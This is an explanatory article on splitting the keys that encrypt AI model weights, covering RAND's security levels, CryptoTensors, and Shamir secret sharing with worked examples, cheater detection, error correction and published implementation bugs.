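# Shamir secret sharing, threshold decryption and distributed key generation for keys that protect model weights

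## Why divide the key that protects model weights?

Secret sharing and threshold cryptography divide control of a cryptographic key among several parties, so that no one can use the key unless a fixed number of them cooperate. The methods are general, and most of the literature on them is unrelated to AI, but the key that decrypts an AI model's weights might be worth dividing this way.

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network acquires in training, and they are most of what a developer gets for the money spent on training. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Somebody who copies the weights needs only hardware and a description of the architecture to run the model, and the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. The weight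 files of frontier models were already terabytes in size in 2024, according to RAND.

### File keys and wrapping keys

A developer who wants a stolen copy of the weights to be useless encrypts them with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. This file key (a "data encryption key" in standards) can't be stored unencrypted beside the weights, so the developer encrypts, or wraps, it with a second key, the wrapping key (a "key encryption key"). The wrapped file key can then be stored and copied with the weights. Replacing the wrapping key is also quick, because the developer only has to re-encrypt the few dozen bytes of the file key, not the terabytes of weights.

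Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CryptoTensors*, describe a file format that works this way. It extends Safetensors, a common format for publishing model weights, which consists of a readable header followed by the raw data. The header lists every tensor (a weight matrix or similar block of numbers) and its position in the file. Saving a protected model takes four steps:

1. The program draws a fresh random file key for each tensor that the developer wants to protect, and encrypts the tensor with it.
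2. It encrypts all these file keys with one master key, which is the wrapping key.
3. It writes the wrapped file keys into the header, along with rules on who may load the model and in what environment.
4. It signs the header, so that nobody can change the rules or the wrapped keys unnoticed.

An encrypted tensor is the same size as an unencrypted one, so existing software can still fetch tensors one at a time. A machine needs the master key to load the model, and it can request the key from a key broker service, a server that checks the signature and the rules in the header before releasing or refusing the key.

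Zhu and colleagues consider the finished file safe to post on a public model hub. In their threat model, the attacker has the whole file and none of the keys. They also assume a trustworthy key broker and put the protection of the broker and of key distribution out of scope. That is a fair limit for a paper about a file format, but it leaves the question of key custody open. The separate tensor keys, of which a model may have hundreds, do not resolve it because one master key opens them all.

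Whoever holds the wrapping key can unlock any copy of the encrypted weights, whether it came from a backup, a discarded disk or a public hub. An attacker needs both the key and a copy, but the key is much easier to steal because it is so much smaller. One of RAND's suggestions is to let researchers run arbitrary code next to the weights on a machine that can send out at most 400 KB per hour. At that rate, leaking a terabyte would take about 285 years, while leaking a 256-bit key, which is 32 bytes, would take less than a third of a second. RAND makes a similar point about side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's power use, sound or radio emissions. Many experts think the full weights are too large to steal this way, but a decryption key is not.

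### Stolen credentials and emergency access

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights. One group involves abusing legitimately held credentials, which RAND says include encryption keys. In RAND's account of the breach at the password manager LastPass, the attackers exploited an old vulnerability in media software on an employee's personal computer, recorded the employee's password as it was typed, and used it to reach sensitive company material. Carelessness is also common, with about 5.5 of every 1,000 code changes on GitHub containing an unprotected secret such as a password or an access key.

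"Break glass" access is more worrying for key custody. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of access control and encryption, certain people in operations, the legal department or law enforcement may be able to reach all the relevant encryption keys, for emergencies or compliance. RAND was particularly concerned about this route because it bypasses most of the defences, leads to material that an attacker can hardly reach otherwise, and is open to some departments that are not technically skilled.

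An attacker could also bribe a key holder. RAND's experts rated the feasibility of bribery at 4 out of 5, meaning a 60 to 80 percent chance of success, for the class of attacker that includes crime syndicates, and at 5 for the most capable states. These ratings are rough averages of opinion and assume a target with only ordinary security. Even so, the risk is high for a developer whose wrapping key depends on one person's honesty.

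RAND's requirements for key storage rise through five security levels, from SL1 (a system that stops amateurs) to SL5 (one that could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states):

- At SL1 the weights have at least 128-bit encryption, on a best-effort basis.
- At SL2 the encryption is 256-bit, anyone who uses a decryption key must authenticate, and all keys sit in a key management system that keeps them out of plaintext files.
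- At SL3 the devices that hold keys run no less-secure applications, and no other organisation shares them.
- At SL4 a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read, generates the key and never lets it out.
- At SL5 there is no recovery system. Whoever loses the key loses the data for good.

None of these measures divides the key. From SL3 on, RAND also recommends that more than one person approve certain actions, but this doesn't divide the key either. At least two people must approve a change to sensitive code, and several, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy of the weights.

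The SL5 rule eliminates break-glass access to keys, so one accident can destroy the only way to decrypt the file. Splitting the key into shares reduces this risk. If any three of five shares are enough to decrypt the file, two can be lost without harm and nobody needs a separate recovery system. It is unclear whether RAND would count the two spare shares as a recovery system.

### Two people, enforced in two ways

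A more recent document, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to requiring a divided key. It targets RAND's top security level and adds requirements to an existing catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1, from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI developers.

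One of those controls is dual authorization, which requires two authorized people to approve a privileged command before it runs. Thiergart and colleagues let each organisation decide which commands need this, with emphasis on those that involve the protected models or the cryptographic keys that guard them. For operations on weights, at least one approver must be a custodian cleared to SenL-5, the highest of five tiers of staff vetting. They reason that private companies have limited ability to vet people against a sophisticated adversary, so compromising one person should not be enough to run such a command.

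For enforcement, they offer either "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows". An attacker has to do quite different things to defeat each.

In a two-person approval workflow, a key service holds the whole wrapping key. One employee requests an operation, a second approves it, and the service checks both approvals before unwrapping the file key. The second approval is a condition in the service's program, which can access the key even when nobody has approved anything. An administrator who can alter the program, or an intruder who takes over the server, may therefore get the key without any approvals. RAND warns of the same weakness in two-person code review, where a "force submit" feature or direct access to the files can bypass the rule.

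With split knowledge, each party keeps a share of the key, and no server has the whole key. Someone who breaks into one server or bribes one person gets only one share. Removing a check in the software doesn't help the attacker, because the other shares are stored elsewhere.

Approval workflows do have advantages over plain secret sharing. Each approval covers one operation, and the service can log it and require that one approver be a custodian. With plain secret sharing, any large enough set of shares recovers the key, so the scheme can't enforce the custodian rule by itself. The machine that combines the shares also holds the whole key, and anyone who controls that machine can keep a copy. Threshold decryption avoids this because each party computes with its own share and nobody assembles the key. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device built to use keys without exporting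 them, makes a workflow safer because an intruder on the server must then defeat the device as well. The developer must still trust the device's maker and whoever administers it.

Splitting the key is most useful when the feared attacker is inside the key service or runs it. Against an ordinary employee with no special privileges, a well-built workflow may work just as well. Neither protects the weights once a machine has decrypted them to run the model. Despite interest in split control, no AI developer appears to have published an account of using threshold cryptography for its weight keys.

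NIST is still gathering public reference material on this cryptography. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invites cryptographers to submit schemes in which several parties jointly sign, decrypt or generate keys while the secret key stays in shares. It sorts submissions into Class N, for operations that NIST already specifies, and Class S, for other operations that are well suited to sharing or have useful extra features. A team must enter at least one of three preview rounds before it can submit a full package. The rounds brought in 26, 10 and 24 write-ups, and the last ended on 13 October 2026. NIST had said it would confirm the package deadlines only after the third round.

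### The arithmetic and the notation

Most of these methods work with whole numbers modulo a prime p, which means keeping only the remainder on division by p after every addition or multiplication. Modulo 23, for example, 15 + 12 = 4 and 5 × 7 = 12. Division works too, because every number except zero has an inverse. Dividing by 5 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 14, because 5 × 14 = 70, which leaves remainder 1. A 256-bit key is a number below 2²⁵⁶, so a prime slightly above 2²⁵⁶ is large enough for any such key.

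Some methods also need a group in which discrete logarithms are hard to compute. A group here is a set whose elements can be multiplied and divided without leaving the set. The powers of 2 modulo 23 form a small one: 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, and then the list repeats. The group has eleven elements, so exponents can be reduced modulo 11. For example, 2⁷ × 2⁹ = 2¹⁶ = 2⁵ = 9, and 13 × 6 also leaves remainder 9 when divided by 23.

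Computing a power is quick even with enormous numbers. Recovering the exponent 7 from 13 is called finding the discrete logarithm. Here anyone can read it off the list, but in a well-chosen group of about 2²⁵⁶ elements, no known method finds it in a feasible time on an ordinary computer, although a large quantum computer could. This kind of security is called computational because it lasts only as long as the problem stays infeasible.

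Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys: anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the private key decrypts. In systems built on discrete logarithms, the private key is a secret exponent x and the public key is gˣ, where g is a fixed, public element of the group. A wrapping key can be such a pair. The machines that save a model then need only the public key to wrap a file key, and they cannot unwrap anything, so the private key is the one to guard. The example in *CryptoTensors* uses a symmetric master key instead. The choice matters for custody because the two kinds of key call for different methods of dividing them.

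The usual notation for a divided key is t-of-n, which means that n holders each keep one share and any t of them, but no fewer, can use the key together. A holder can be a person, device or organisation. Some papers instead write t for the number of corrupted holders that a scheme tolerates, so their t = 2 describes a 3-of-n scheme.

A made-up example shows what the two numbers buy. Suppose that each holder has a 5 percent chance of being robbed in a given year, and separately a 5 percent chance of losing what it keeps:

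| Arrangement | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that the key is lost |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Five holders with a full copy each | 23% | under 0.0001% |
| Five holders, 3-of-5 shares | 0.12% | 0.12% |

Full copies of the key protect against loss but make theft easier, while 3-of-5 sharing cuts both risks about fortyfold compared with a single holder. These figures hold only if the holders fail independently. If all five run the same software under the same administrator, an attacker can get three shares at once through one flaw or one bribe, and the chance of theft rises back toward that of a single holder.

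## How can a key be split so that too few shares reveal nothing?

A 3-of-5 arrangement protects against theft only if two stolen shares are useless to the thief. Cutting the key into pieces does not achieve this. If eight holders each keep 32 bits of a 256-bit key, any seven of them lack only 32 bits, and a laptop can try all 4.3 billion possibilities. Encrypting the key under another key would "change the problem rather than solve it", as Shamir remarked of further encryptions in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), because somebody must then protect that second key.

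With the methods below, an attacker who has too few shares learns nothing about the key, however much computing power they have. This property is called perfect secrecy.

### Additive sharing

The simplest such method requires all n holders to recover the key. The dealer, who knows the key, draws n − 1 random numbers modulo a prime p and gives one to each of the first n − 1 holders. The last holder gets the key minus the sum of those numbers, modulo p. Adding all n shares modulo p returns the key.

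Suppose p = 31, the key is 17 and there are three holders. The dealer draws 20 and 29 as the first two shares. The third share is the correction, 17 − 20 − 29 = −32, which is 30 modulo 31. The three shares add up to 79, which leaves a remainder of 17, the key, when divided by 31.

Any two of these holders know nothing about the key. Holders 1 and 2 have only the dealer's random draws, which are unrelated to the key. Holders 1 and 3 have the correction, but it depends on the draw of 29, which they have never seen. That draw was equally likely to be any of the 31 numbers, so the correction was too, whatever the key was. The same argument works for any n. If the missing share is a random draw, the correction is equally likely to be any number, whatever the key is, and if the missing share is the correction, only random draws remain.

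For keys stored as bits, the usual choice is exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. Chaum's *How to Keep a Secret Alive* traces this version to Horst Feistel, who proposed it in 1970.

The drawback is that losing one share loses the key. In *On Secret Sharing Systems* (1983), Karnin, Greene and Hellman called this the "silverfish threat", after an insect that eats punch cards, which people then used to store keys.

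Additive sharing can work with a lower threshold, but the number of pieces grows quickly. Shamir began his paper with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them, but no five, can open it. Each group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open but everyone else can. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. Replacing the locks with random numbers would require 462 numbers that add up to the secret, each held by six people.

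### Shamir's scheme

Shamir's scheme gives each holder a single number, whatever the threshold. It relies on the fact that t points with different x-values determine exactly one polynomial of degree at most t − 1. For example, two points determine a straight line, and three determine a parabola.

To share a secret s with a t-of-n threshold:

1. The dealer picks a prime p larger than both s and n.
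2. The dealer draws t − 1 coefficients independently and uniformly from 0 to p − 1.
3. These coefficients and the secret define the polynomial f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹, so that f(0) = s.
4. Holder i gets the point (i, f(i)), with all arithmetic modulo p.

For a 3-of-5 example modulo 31, let the secret be 17 and let the dealer draw the coefficients 8 and 3. Then f(x) = 17 + 8x + 3x², and the five shares, f(1) to f(5), are 28, 14, 6, 4 and 8. The second share is 17 + 16 + 12 = 45, which is 14 modulo 31.

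To recover the secret, any three holders send their points to a combiner. It doesn't need the whole polynomial, only its value at zero, which Lagrange interpolation gives as a weighted sum of the shares. The weight for holder i is its Lagrange coefficient. It is the product of j / (j − i) over the other holders j who take part. For holders 1, 2 and 3 the coefficients are:

- holder 1: 2/(2 − 1) × 3/(3 − 1) = 3
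- holder 2: 1/(1 − 2) × 3/(3 − 2) = −3
- holder 3: 1/(1 − 3) × 2/(2 − 3) = 1

The weighted sum is 3 × 28 − 3 × 14 + 1 × 6 = 48, which is 17 modulo 31.

This works because each coefficient is the value at zero of a degree-2 polynomial that equals 1 at holder i's point and 0 at the other holders' points. Multiplying each polynomial by its holder's share and adding the results gives a polynomial of degree 2 or less that passes through all three points. Only one such polynomial exists, so the sum must be f.

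For holders 2, 4 and 5, the coefficients are instead 10/3, −5 and 8/3. The inverse of 3 modulo 31 is 21, so these become 24, 26 and 13. The sum is 24 × 14 + 26 × 4 + 13 × 8 = 544, which again leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 31. The coefficients depend only on which holders take part, so they can be public.

Shamir suggested setting n = 2t − 1, as in a 3-of-5 scheme. If two of the five shares are lost, a thief who copies two of the remaining three still learns nothing about the key.

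### Why two shares out of three say nothing

If an attacker has t − 1 shares, adding any candidate secret as the value at zero gives t points, and exactly one polynomial of degree at most t − 1 fits them. So each candidate corresponds to exactly one set of coefficients that would have produced the stolen shares. The dealer was equally likely to draw any set, so the stolen shares are equally probable whatever the secret is and give the attacker no information about it.

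In the example, an attacker with shares 1 and 2, which are 28 and 14, faces 31 possibilities. Here are five of them:

| Candidate secret | The only polynomial that fits | Share 3 would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18x + 10x² | 20 |
| 11 | 11 + 17x | 0 |
| 17 | 17 + 8x + 3x² | 6 |
| 18 | 18 + 22x + 19x² | 7 |
| 30 | 30 + 4x + 25x² | 19 |

More computing power doesn't help, because the attacker can already list every possibility and has no way to choose among them.

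Shamir described the remaining candidates as equally likely, which assumes that the attacker knew nothing beforehand. *Secret Sharing Homomorphisms* (Benaloh, 1987) uses a more careful definition by Kothari, in which each possible secret is as probable after the attacker sees t − 1 shares as it was before. If the attacker already suspects that someone derived the key from a weak password, those shares don't change that suspicion.

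### Blakley's planes

Shamir's paper appeared as an MIT memo in May 1979, and George Blakley independently presented a geometric scheme that June. According to Chaum, his technical report described a partial-key method a few months before either.

In Blakley's scheme, the secret is one coordinate of a point in t-dimensional space, and each share is a hyperplane through that point (TU Berlin, *Blakley's Scheme and Alternative Constructions*). When t = 3, the shares are planes. Three of them meet at the point, while two meet in a line. The dealer has to choose the planes so that the secret coordinate takes every possible value along the line where any two meet. Otherwise, two holders could rule out some values.

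Shamir's scheme can be pictured the same way. In the example, holder 1 knows that s + a₁ + a₂ = 28 and holder 2 knows that s + 2a₁ + 4a₂ = 14. Each equation describes a plane in the space of possible secrets and coefficients. Karnin and colleagues showed that Shamir's scheme is a special case of a general linear method, which they also describe as a deterministic version of Blakley's. With Shamir's choice of planes, any three meet in exactly one point and no holder has to store a full equation.

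### The conditions behind the proof

**The coefficients must be uniform.** Even the leading coefficient must be allowed to be zero. A programmer might reject zero to make sure that the polynomial has degree exactly 2, but then the attacker in the table can rule out the secret 11, the only candidate whose polynomial is a straight line. This excludes only one value in 31, but if the dealer shared the same secret repeatedly, each round could exclude another wrong value.

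*Shamir's Secret-Sharing for Mnemonic Codes* (Rusnak, Vejpustek and colleagues, 2017), a draft standard for backing up cryptocurrency wallets, departed further from uniformly random coefficients. It put four bytes of a hash of the secret into the leading coefficients so that software could confirm a correct recovery. (A hash is a short fingerprint that is easy to compute but hard to reverse.) An attacker with t − 1 shares can therefore test a guess at the secret by computing the leading coefficients it implies and comparing them with the hash of the guess. Only about one wrong guess in 4.3 billion passes. Searching all 128-bit secrets is still infeasible, but the secrecy is now computational rather than perfect.

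Coefficients that look uniform don't protect the key if an attacker can predict them. Schneier on Security's *Sharing Secrets Among Friends* (1992) warns that a scheme with poorly generated coefficients is only as good as its random number generator. In practice, the secrecy is usually less than perfect, because computers stretch a short random seed into many numbers, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could in principle search for the seed.

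**The arithmetic must take place in a finite field**, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide by anything except zero. The remainders modulo a prime form such a field. Ordinary integers do not, and shares computed with them leak information about the secret. Without reduction modulo 31, the shares in the example would be 28, 45, 68, 97 and 132. Holder 5 knows that 132 = s + 5a₁ + 25a₂. Both coefficient terms are multiples of 5, so the secret leaves remainder 2 on division by 5, just as 132 does. If holders 1 and 2 combine their shares and know that the coefficients aren't negative, they can narrow the secret to six values: 11, 13, 15, 17, 19 and 21.

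Larger coefficients would shrink the leak but could not eliminate it. Chor and Kushilevitz (1993), in *Secret sharing over infinite domains*, proved that no perfect scheme exists when the secrets and shares come from a countably infinite set, such as all integers or all bit strings. A key has a fixed length, so restricting the scheme to a large enough finite set does not exclude any keys.

Reducing modulo a number that isn't prime also fails. Modulo 256, a 2-of-3 scheme gives holder 2 the share s + 2a₁, which is even exactly when the secret s is even. Holders 1 and 3 can only narrow the secret to two candidates, because their points differ by 2, which has no inverse modulo 256.

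**The holders' points must be distinct and nonzero.** Two holders at the same point have the same share, so together they count as one holder toward the threshold. A holder at x = 0 has the secret itself. This limits a scheme modulo 31 to 30 holders, since the next point, 31, equals 0 modulo 31.

### How long a share must be

Each share in Shamir's scheme is about as long as the secret, and Karnin and colleagues proved that no perfect threshold scheme can have shorter shares. Perfect secrecy means that any t − 1 shares leave every key possible. One more share must determine the key, so with the first t − 1 shares fixed, each possible key requires a different value of the last share. If there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, the last share must have at least 2²⁵⁶ possible values, which takes at least 256 bits. Any share could be the last one added, so the bound applies to all of them.

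Shares can be shorter if the scheme gives up some secrecy. In an example from Karnin and colleagues, ten holders with 100 bits each can recover a 1,000-bit secret. Any nine learn nothing about any single 100-bit segment, but they learn a great deal about the segments together. *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (2025) describes another way to shorten shares, by encrypting the secret and settling for computational security. Access rules more complex than t-of-n can require longer shares, and *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling* (2026) constructs some for which the length of one share must grow in proportion to the number of participants.

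The bound hardly matters for a 32-byte key, because five shares take up only 160 bytes, plus a few more to record which holder has which point.

### Sharing a real 256-bit key

A dealer can treat the whole key as one number and work modulo a prime slightly above 2²⁵⁶. This follows Shamir's description directly, but the software must handle numbers far longer than a processor's registers.

The other common way is to share each of the 32 bytes separately, with a fresh polynomial for each. Rusnak and colleagues chose this because it is easy to program. The arithmetic uses GF(2⁸), also written GF(256), a field with one element for each of the 256 values of a byte. This differs from arithmetic modulo 256. Addition and subtraction are both exclusive-or. To multiply a byte by 2, a program shifts its bits one place to the left and, if a 1 drops off the end, takes the exclusive-or with 27. Multiplying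 by a larger number combines this step with additions. The AES cipher uses the same field, so many programs already contain the code.

In a 2-of-3 example, the secret byte is 65 and the random coefficient is 150. Doubling 150 in this field gives 55, and tripling it gives 161. The exclusive-or of 65 with each of 150, 55 and 161 gives the three shares, 215, 118 and 224. To recover the secret, holders 1 and 2 take the exclusive-or of their shares. The secret cancels, leaving 161, which is three times the coefficient. Dividing by 3 in the field gives 150, and the exclusive-or of 150 with the first share gives 65.

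GF(2⁸) has 255 nonzero points, which allows up to 255 holders. It is as secure as the large prime against someone who has t − 1 complete shares. The two differ when an attacker gets part of every share. Rusnak and colleagues point out that the first few bytes of t shares are enough to compute the first few bytes of the secret. They knew of no proof that a larger field prevents such leaks, and their preliminary work suggested that it sometimes doesn't. Their remedy was to scramble the secret before sharing it, using a reversible transformation that makes every byte of the result depend on the whole input.

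### Adding and scaling shares

Shamir's scheme is linear, so holders can add shared secrets, or multiply one by a public number, without reconstructing them. Benaloh states the rule for addition as "the sum of the shares of the secrets are shares of the sum". The rule holds because adding two polynomials adds their values at every point, including zero.

Suppose the five holders also have shares of a second secret, 5, from the polynomial 5 + 2x + 10x². Holders 1, 2 and 3 have 17, 18 and 8. Each adds this to the earlier share, which gives 14, 1 and 14 modulo 31. Interpolation then gives 3 × 14 − 3 × 1 + 14 = 53, which is 22, the sum of the secrets 17 and 5. Nobody has computed either secret on the way. To multiply the first secret by 4, each holder multiplies its own share by 4. To add a public constant, each holder adds it to its share. (In additive sharing only one holder should do so, because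 otherwise the sum would contain the constant n times.)

Multiplying two shared secrets is harder. The product of two polynomials of degree 2 has degree 4, so determining it takes all five holders' shares instead of three. Existing protocols for multiplication require the holders to exchange messages.

The holders can replace their shares without changing the key. Each holder adds to their old share a share of the same random polynomial, whose value at zero is 0, so the new shares belong to a new polynomial with the same secret. Shamir recommended doing this frequently, because a thief can't combine shares stolen before a change with shares stolen after it.

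Chaum worked out how to replace a holder who dies or disappears. Each holder splits their own share among the others in advance. When a holder is lost, enough of the others send their pieces of the missing share to the replacement, who recovers it without anyone having to assemble the key.

### What perfect secrecy is worth for a weight key

Suppose an attacker has stolen two shares of a 3-of-5 wrapping key and also has the encrypted weights, with the wrapped file key in the header. The two shares reveal nothing about the wrapping key, but the attacker can use the file to test guesses. Only one wrapping key will unwrap a file key that decrypts the file into working weights, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every key, without using any shares.

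Karnin and colleagues proposed publishing a one-way image of the secret, such as a plaintext and its encryption under the secret key, so that holders could check a recovery. They noted that publishing this image likewise reduces the system from unconditional to computational security. An encrypted weight file is also a public image of its key, at least once the file has leaked.

Trying every possible 256-bit symmetric key is impractical, since a machine that tried a billion billion keys per second would need more than 10⁵¹ years. If the key were simply cut into eight pieces, an attacker who stole seven could find the last by trial in seconds or minutes. With Shamir's scheme, an attacker who is one share short has no better chance of finding the key than one who has none, whatever progress mathematicians make.

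The situation is worse if the wrapping key is the private half of a public-key pair. A large quantum computer could then calculate it from the public key without any of the shares, even though the shares would still be perfectly secret.

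## What goes wrong when a share is false or the code is faulty?

Shamir's scheme has perfect secrecy, which protects the key from groups that are too small. But it has no integrity check, so a large enough group can recover the wrong key. The combiner accepts any numbers as shares, and the result always looks like a possible key.

In the 3-of-5 example modulo 31, holders 1, 2 and 3 have the shares 28, 14 and 6, and the secret is 17. Suppose holder 3 submits 7 instead of 6. The combiner computes 3 × 28 − 3 × 14 + 1 × 7 = 49, which is 18 modulo 31, so the other two holders believe the secret is 18. Holder 3 knows that its share has a coefficient of 1 and that it submitted 1 too much, so it subtracts 1 from the announced result and gets 17.

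### A holder who lies

*How To Share a Secret with Cheaters* (Tompa and Woll, 1988) described this attack for any threshold. The Lagrange coefficients are public, so a single cheater can work out how any change to their share will change the result. If every valid key is below 2²⁵⁶, using a prime far above that doesn't stop the attack by itself. A random wrong result would almost certainly be too large to be a key, but the cheater can choose to change the result by 1, and the number next to a valid key is almost always valid too.

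A scheme with perfect secrecy can make successful cheating very unlikely, but not impossible. One honest share is compatible with every possible secret, so for any wrong secret there are false shares that would produce it, and a cheater might guess them.

Tompa and Woll's remedy uses a larger prime and secret points. The dealer gives each holder a different random point, instead of using the points 1 to n, and the holder keeps both the point and the polynomial's value there secret. A cheater who doesn't know the other points can't compute the Lagrange coefficients.

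Suppose t − 1 cheaters want to deceive one honest holder. Their false shares, together with any wrong secret, determine one polynomial. The honest holder accepts that secret only if their own share lies on this polynomial. The false polynomial differs from the true one, so the two meet in at most t − 1 places. The honest holder's point is equally likely to be any of p − t numbers. If there are N possible secrets, the cheaters therefore succeed with probability at most (N − 1)(t − 1)/(p − t), even if they know the true polynomial.

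For a 256-bit key and a threshold of three, a 338-bit prime is enough to bring this probability below 2⁻⁸⁰. Each holder then stores about 85 bytes instead of 32.

The other holders' points must stay secret until everyone has committed to the share they will submit. Brickell and Stinson therefore noted in *The Detection of Cheaters in Threshold Schemes* (1990) that the holders must release their shares simultaneously. Sending the shares privately to an honest combiner has the same effect.

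Cheaters can still learn the secret from the honest shares, even if the honest holders notice the fraud. To prevent this, Tompa and Woll hide the secret among dummies. The dealer might share 100 values separately, with the secret at one random position and the same dummy value at the other 99. The holders recover the values one at a time and stop at the first that isn't the dummy. A false share in a dummy round almost certainly produces an invalid value, which exposes the fraud before anyone has the secret. The cheaters therefore have to guess the right round, with about a 1 in 100 chance of success. Every holder has to store 100 times as much.

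This matters less for a weight key if the combiner uses the key without announcing it. A liar then learns nothing and can only prevent the others from opening the file. But the combiner should test the recovered key on an existing file before encrypting anything new. Otherwise it might encrypt the next set of weights under the wrong key, and the correct shares would not open them.

### Finding out who lied

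Tompa and Woll's method detects cheating but doesn't identify the cheater. Brickell and Stinson modified Blakley's geometric scheme to do so. Each share is a point in space, and each holder also gets a set of planes, one through every other holder's point. A false point will almost certainly miss the honest holders' planes. The scheme falls slightly short of perfect secrecy, because two dishonest holders in a 3-of-5 scheme can rule out up to four possible keys. With about 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, this makes no practical difference.

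A simpler option is for the dealer to sign each share digitally, so that the combiner can reject any share whose signature doesn't match. Tompa and Woll avoided signatures because their security rests on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard. This objection is weak for a weight key, since encrypting the weights already relies on such assumptions. If the holders refresh their shares, however, the old signatures no longer match.

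Signatures don't help if a dishonest dealer signs inconsistent shares. Holders can detect bad shares with commitments, which are public values they can check their shares against.

### Correcting errors with spare shares

If more than t holders take part, the combiner can find false shares without any change to Shamir's scheme. McEliece and Sarwate (1981) pointed out in *On sharing secrets and Reed-Solomon codes* that the scheme is closely related to Reed–Solomon codes, a family of error-correcting codes. A Reed–Solomon code represents a message as a polynomial and sends its values at more points than the receiver needs, so the receiver can repair some damaged values. Shamir's shares are also values of a polynomial, so the same decoding methods work on them.

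Correcting e false shares requires t + 2e shares in total. The true polynomial then passes through at least t + e of them. If another polynomial also passed through t + e of the shares, the two polynomials would have at least t shares in common. But t points determine a polynomial of degree t − 1, so the two polynomials would be the same.

With t = 3 and e = 1, this comes to five shares. Suppose all five holders take part and holder 3 again submits 7, so the combiner has 28, 14, 7, 4 and 8. Of the ten possible groups of three holders, the four without holder 3 all give 17, while the other six give 18, 15, 8, 9, 12 and 27. The combiner therefore takes 17 as the secret. The polynomial through the other four shares equals 6 at point 3, not 7, so the combiner also learns that holder 3's share was false.

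With only four shares, the combiner can detect one false share but not correct it. If holder 5 is absent, the four possible groups of three give 17, 18, 15 and 9, and the combiner can't tell that 17 is correct. With three shares there is only one group, so the combiner can't detect a false share.

Two liars can defeat the error correction in a 3-of-5 scheme. If holders 3 and 4 both submit 7, the five shares are 28, 14, 7, 7 and 8. The first four fit the polynomial 18 + 22x + 19x², so the decoder returns the wrong secret, 18, and identifies holder 5's honest share as false. The liars can do this without knowing anyone else's share.

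Lecture notes from MIT (2025) give the same limit in another form. Recovery works if fewer than (n − t + 1)/2 of all n shares are false, and no decoder can do better. A scheme with a threshold of three needs seven holders to correct two false shares. Cevallos, Fehr and colleagues (2012) studied schemes that tolerate false shares from up to just under half the holders, such as two out of five, but these schemes need longer shares.

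### Testing the recovered key

The combiner can also test the key itself. Authenticated encryption adds a short tag to the ciphertext, and decryption with the wrong key fails because the tag doesn't match. If the developer wraps the file key this way, a false share causes an error instead of producing a plausible but wrong file key. With only three shares, however, the combiner can't tell which one is false.

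With all five shares, however, this test does better than Reed–Solomon decoding alone. The combiner can try the ten groups of three until one produces a key that passes. Even if two holders lie, the three honest ones form a group that works, and any other share that does not lie on their polynomial is false. The number of groups grows quickly with the number of holders, but even an 11-of-21 scheme has only 352,716.

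An attacker can also use the tag to check guesses at the key, but a leaked weight file already allows that.

A simple checksum stored with the secret is weaker. Many common checksums are linear, so a given change to the data changes the checksum predictably. If the dealer shares the checksum along with the key, a cheater can alter both so that they still match. Such a checksum can detect typing errors and disk damage, but not deliberate cheating.

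### Faulty points

Bugs can ruin the scheme even when every holder is honest. Most of the bugs below don't prevent the key from being recovered, so splitting a key and putting it back together won't reveal them.

A share at point zero, or at any multiple of the prime, is the secret itself. In the example modulo 31, a program that rejects only the point 0 will accept 31.

The security company Trail of Bits, in *Disclosing Shamir’s Secret Sharing vulnerabilities and announcing ZKDocs* (2021), reported this bug in six software projects that implement threshold signatures, in which several parties sign jointly with a divided key. One of them was Binance's tss-lib, which used each participant's ID as their point. The affected programs rejected an ID of zero but did not first reduce the ID modulo the group order, which takes the place of the prime here. Each participant in these protocols also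 acts as a dealer, so a malicious participant with a suitable ID could obtain the other participants' secrets.

Trail of Bits also found a bug involving repeated points. To compute a Lagrange coefficient, a program divides by the difference between two points. If the points are equal modulo the prime, as 3 and 34 are modulo 31, the difference is zero and has no inverse. The affected programs didn't check for this and crashed, so one participant could shut down the others' machines.

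The fix for both bugs is to reduce every number before comparing it and to check that each inverse exists. Trail of Bits found the first leak on 19 October 2021. By 20 December, five of the six projects had released fixes, and the sixth, Clover Network, had not replied. Binance and Swingby each had to release another patch for a later bug. Trail of Bits blamed the bugs on a lack of practical documentation for these methods and published its own guide, ZKDocs.

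A developer who is the only dealer for a weight key can avoid both problems by numbering the holders from 1 to n. The risk is greater when holders choose their own IDs or software derives them from names or network addresses.

### Faulty coefficients

RustSec's *Bias of Polynomial Coefficients in Secret Sharing* (2024) describes a flaw in sharks, a library for the Rust programming language. The library split secrets byte by byte but drew coefficients from 1 to 255 instead of 0 to 255, so they were never zero.

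In a 2-of-n scheme, a holder's share of a byte equals the byte itself only when the coefficient is zero. Because sharks never used zero, each share ruled out one possible value of the byte. Cure53, the company that found the bug, estimated that an attacker could reconstruct a secret after it had been split 500 to 1,500 times, under ideal conditions. After 1,500 splits, fewer than one wrong value per byte would remain on average.

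A developer who splits a weight key again whenever a holder leaves is unlikely to reach these numbers, but an automated service might. Changing the lower limit to zero fixes the bug. The maintainer of sharks could not be reached, so other programmers published the fix in a separate library called blahaj.

Reusing coefficients is much more dangerous. If the dealer also shares the secret 5 with the old coefficients 8 and 3, holder 1 gets 16 in addition to 28. These shares differ by 12, as do the two secrets, 17 and 5. Anyone who has both of one holder's shares and later learns one secret can calculate the other. If a program uses the same coefficients for all 32 bytes of a key, one holder can compute how every byte differs from the first, which leaves only 256 possible keys.

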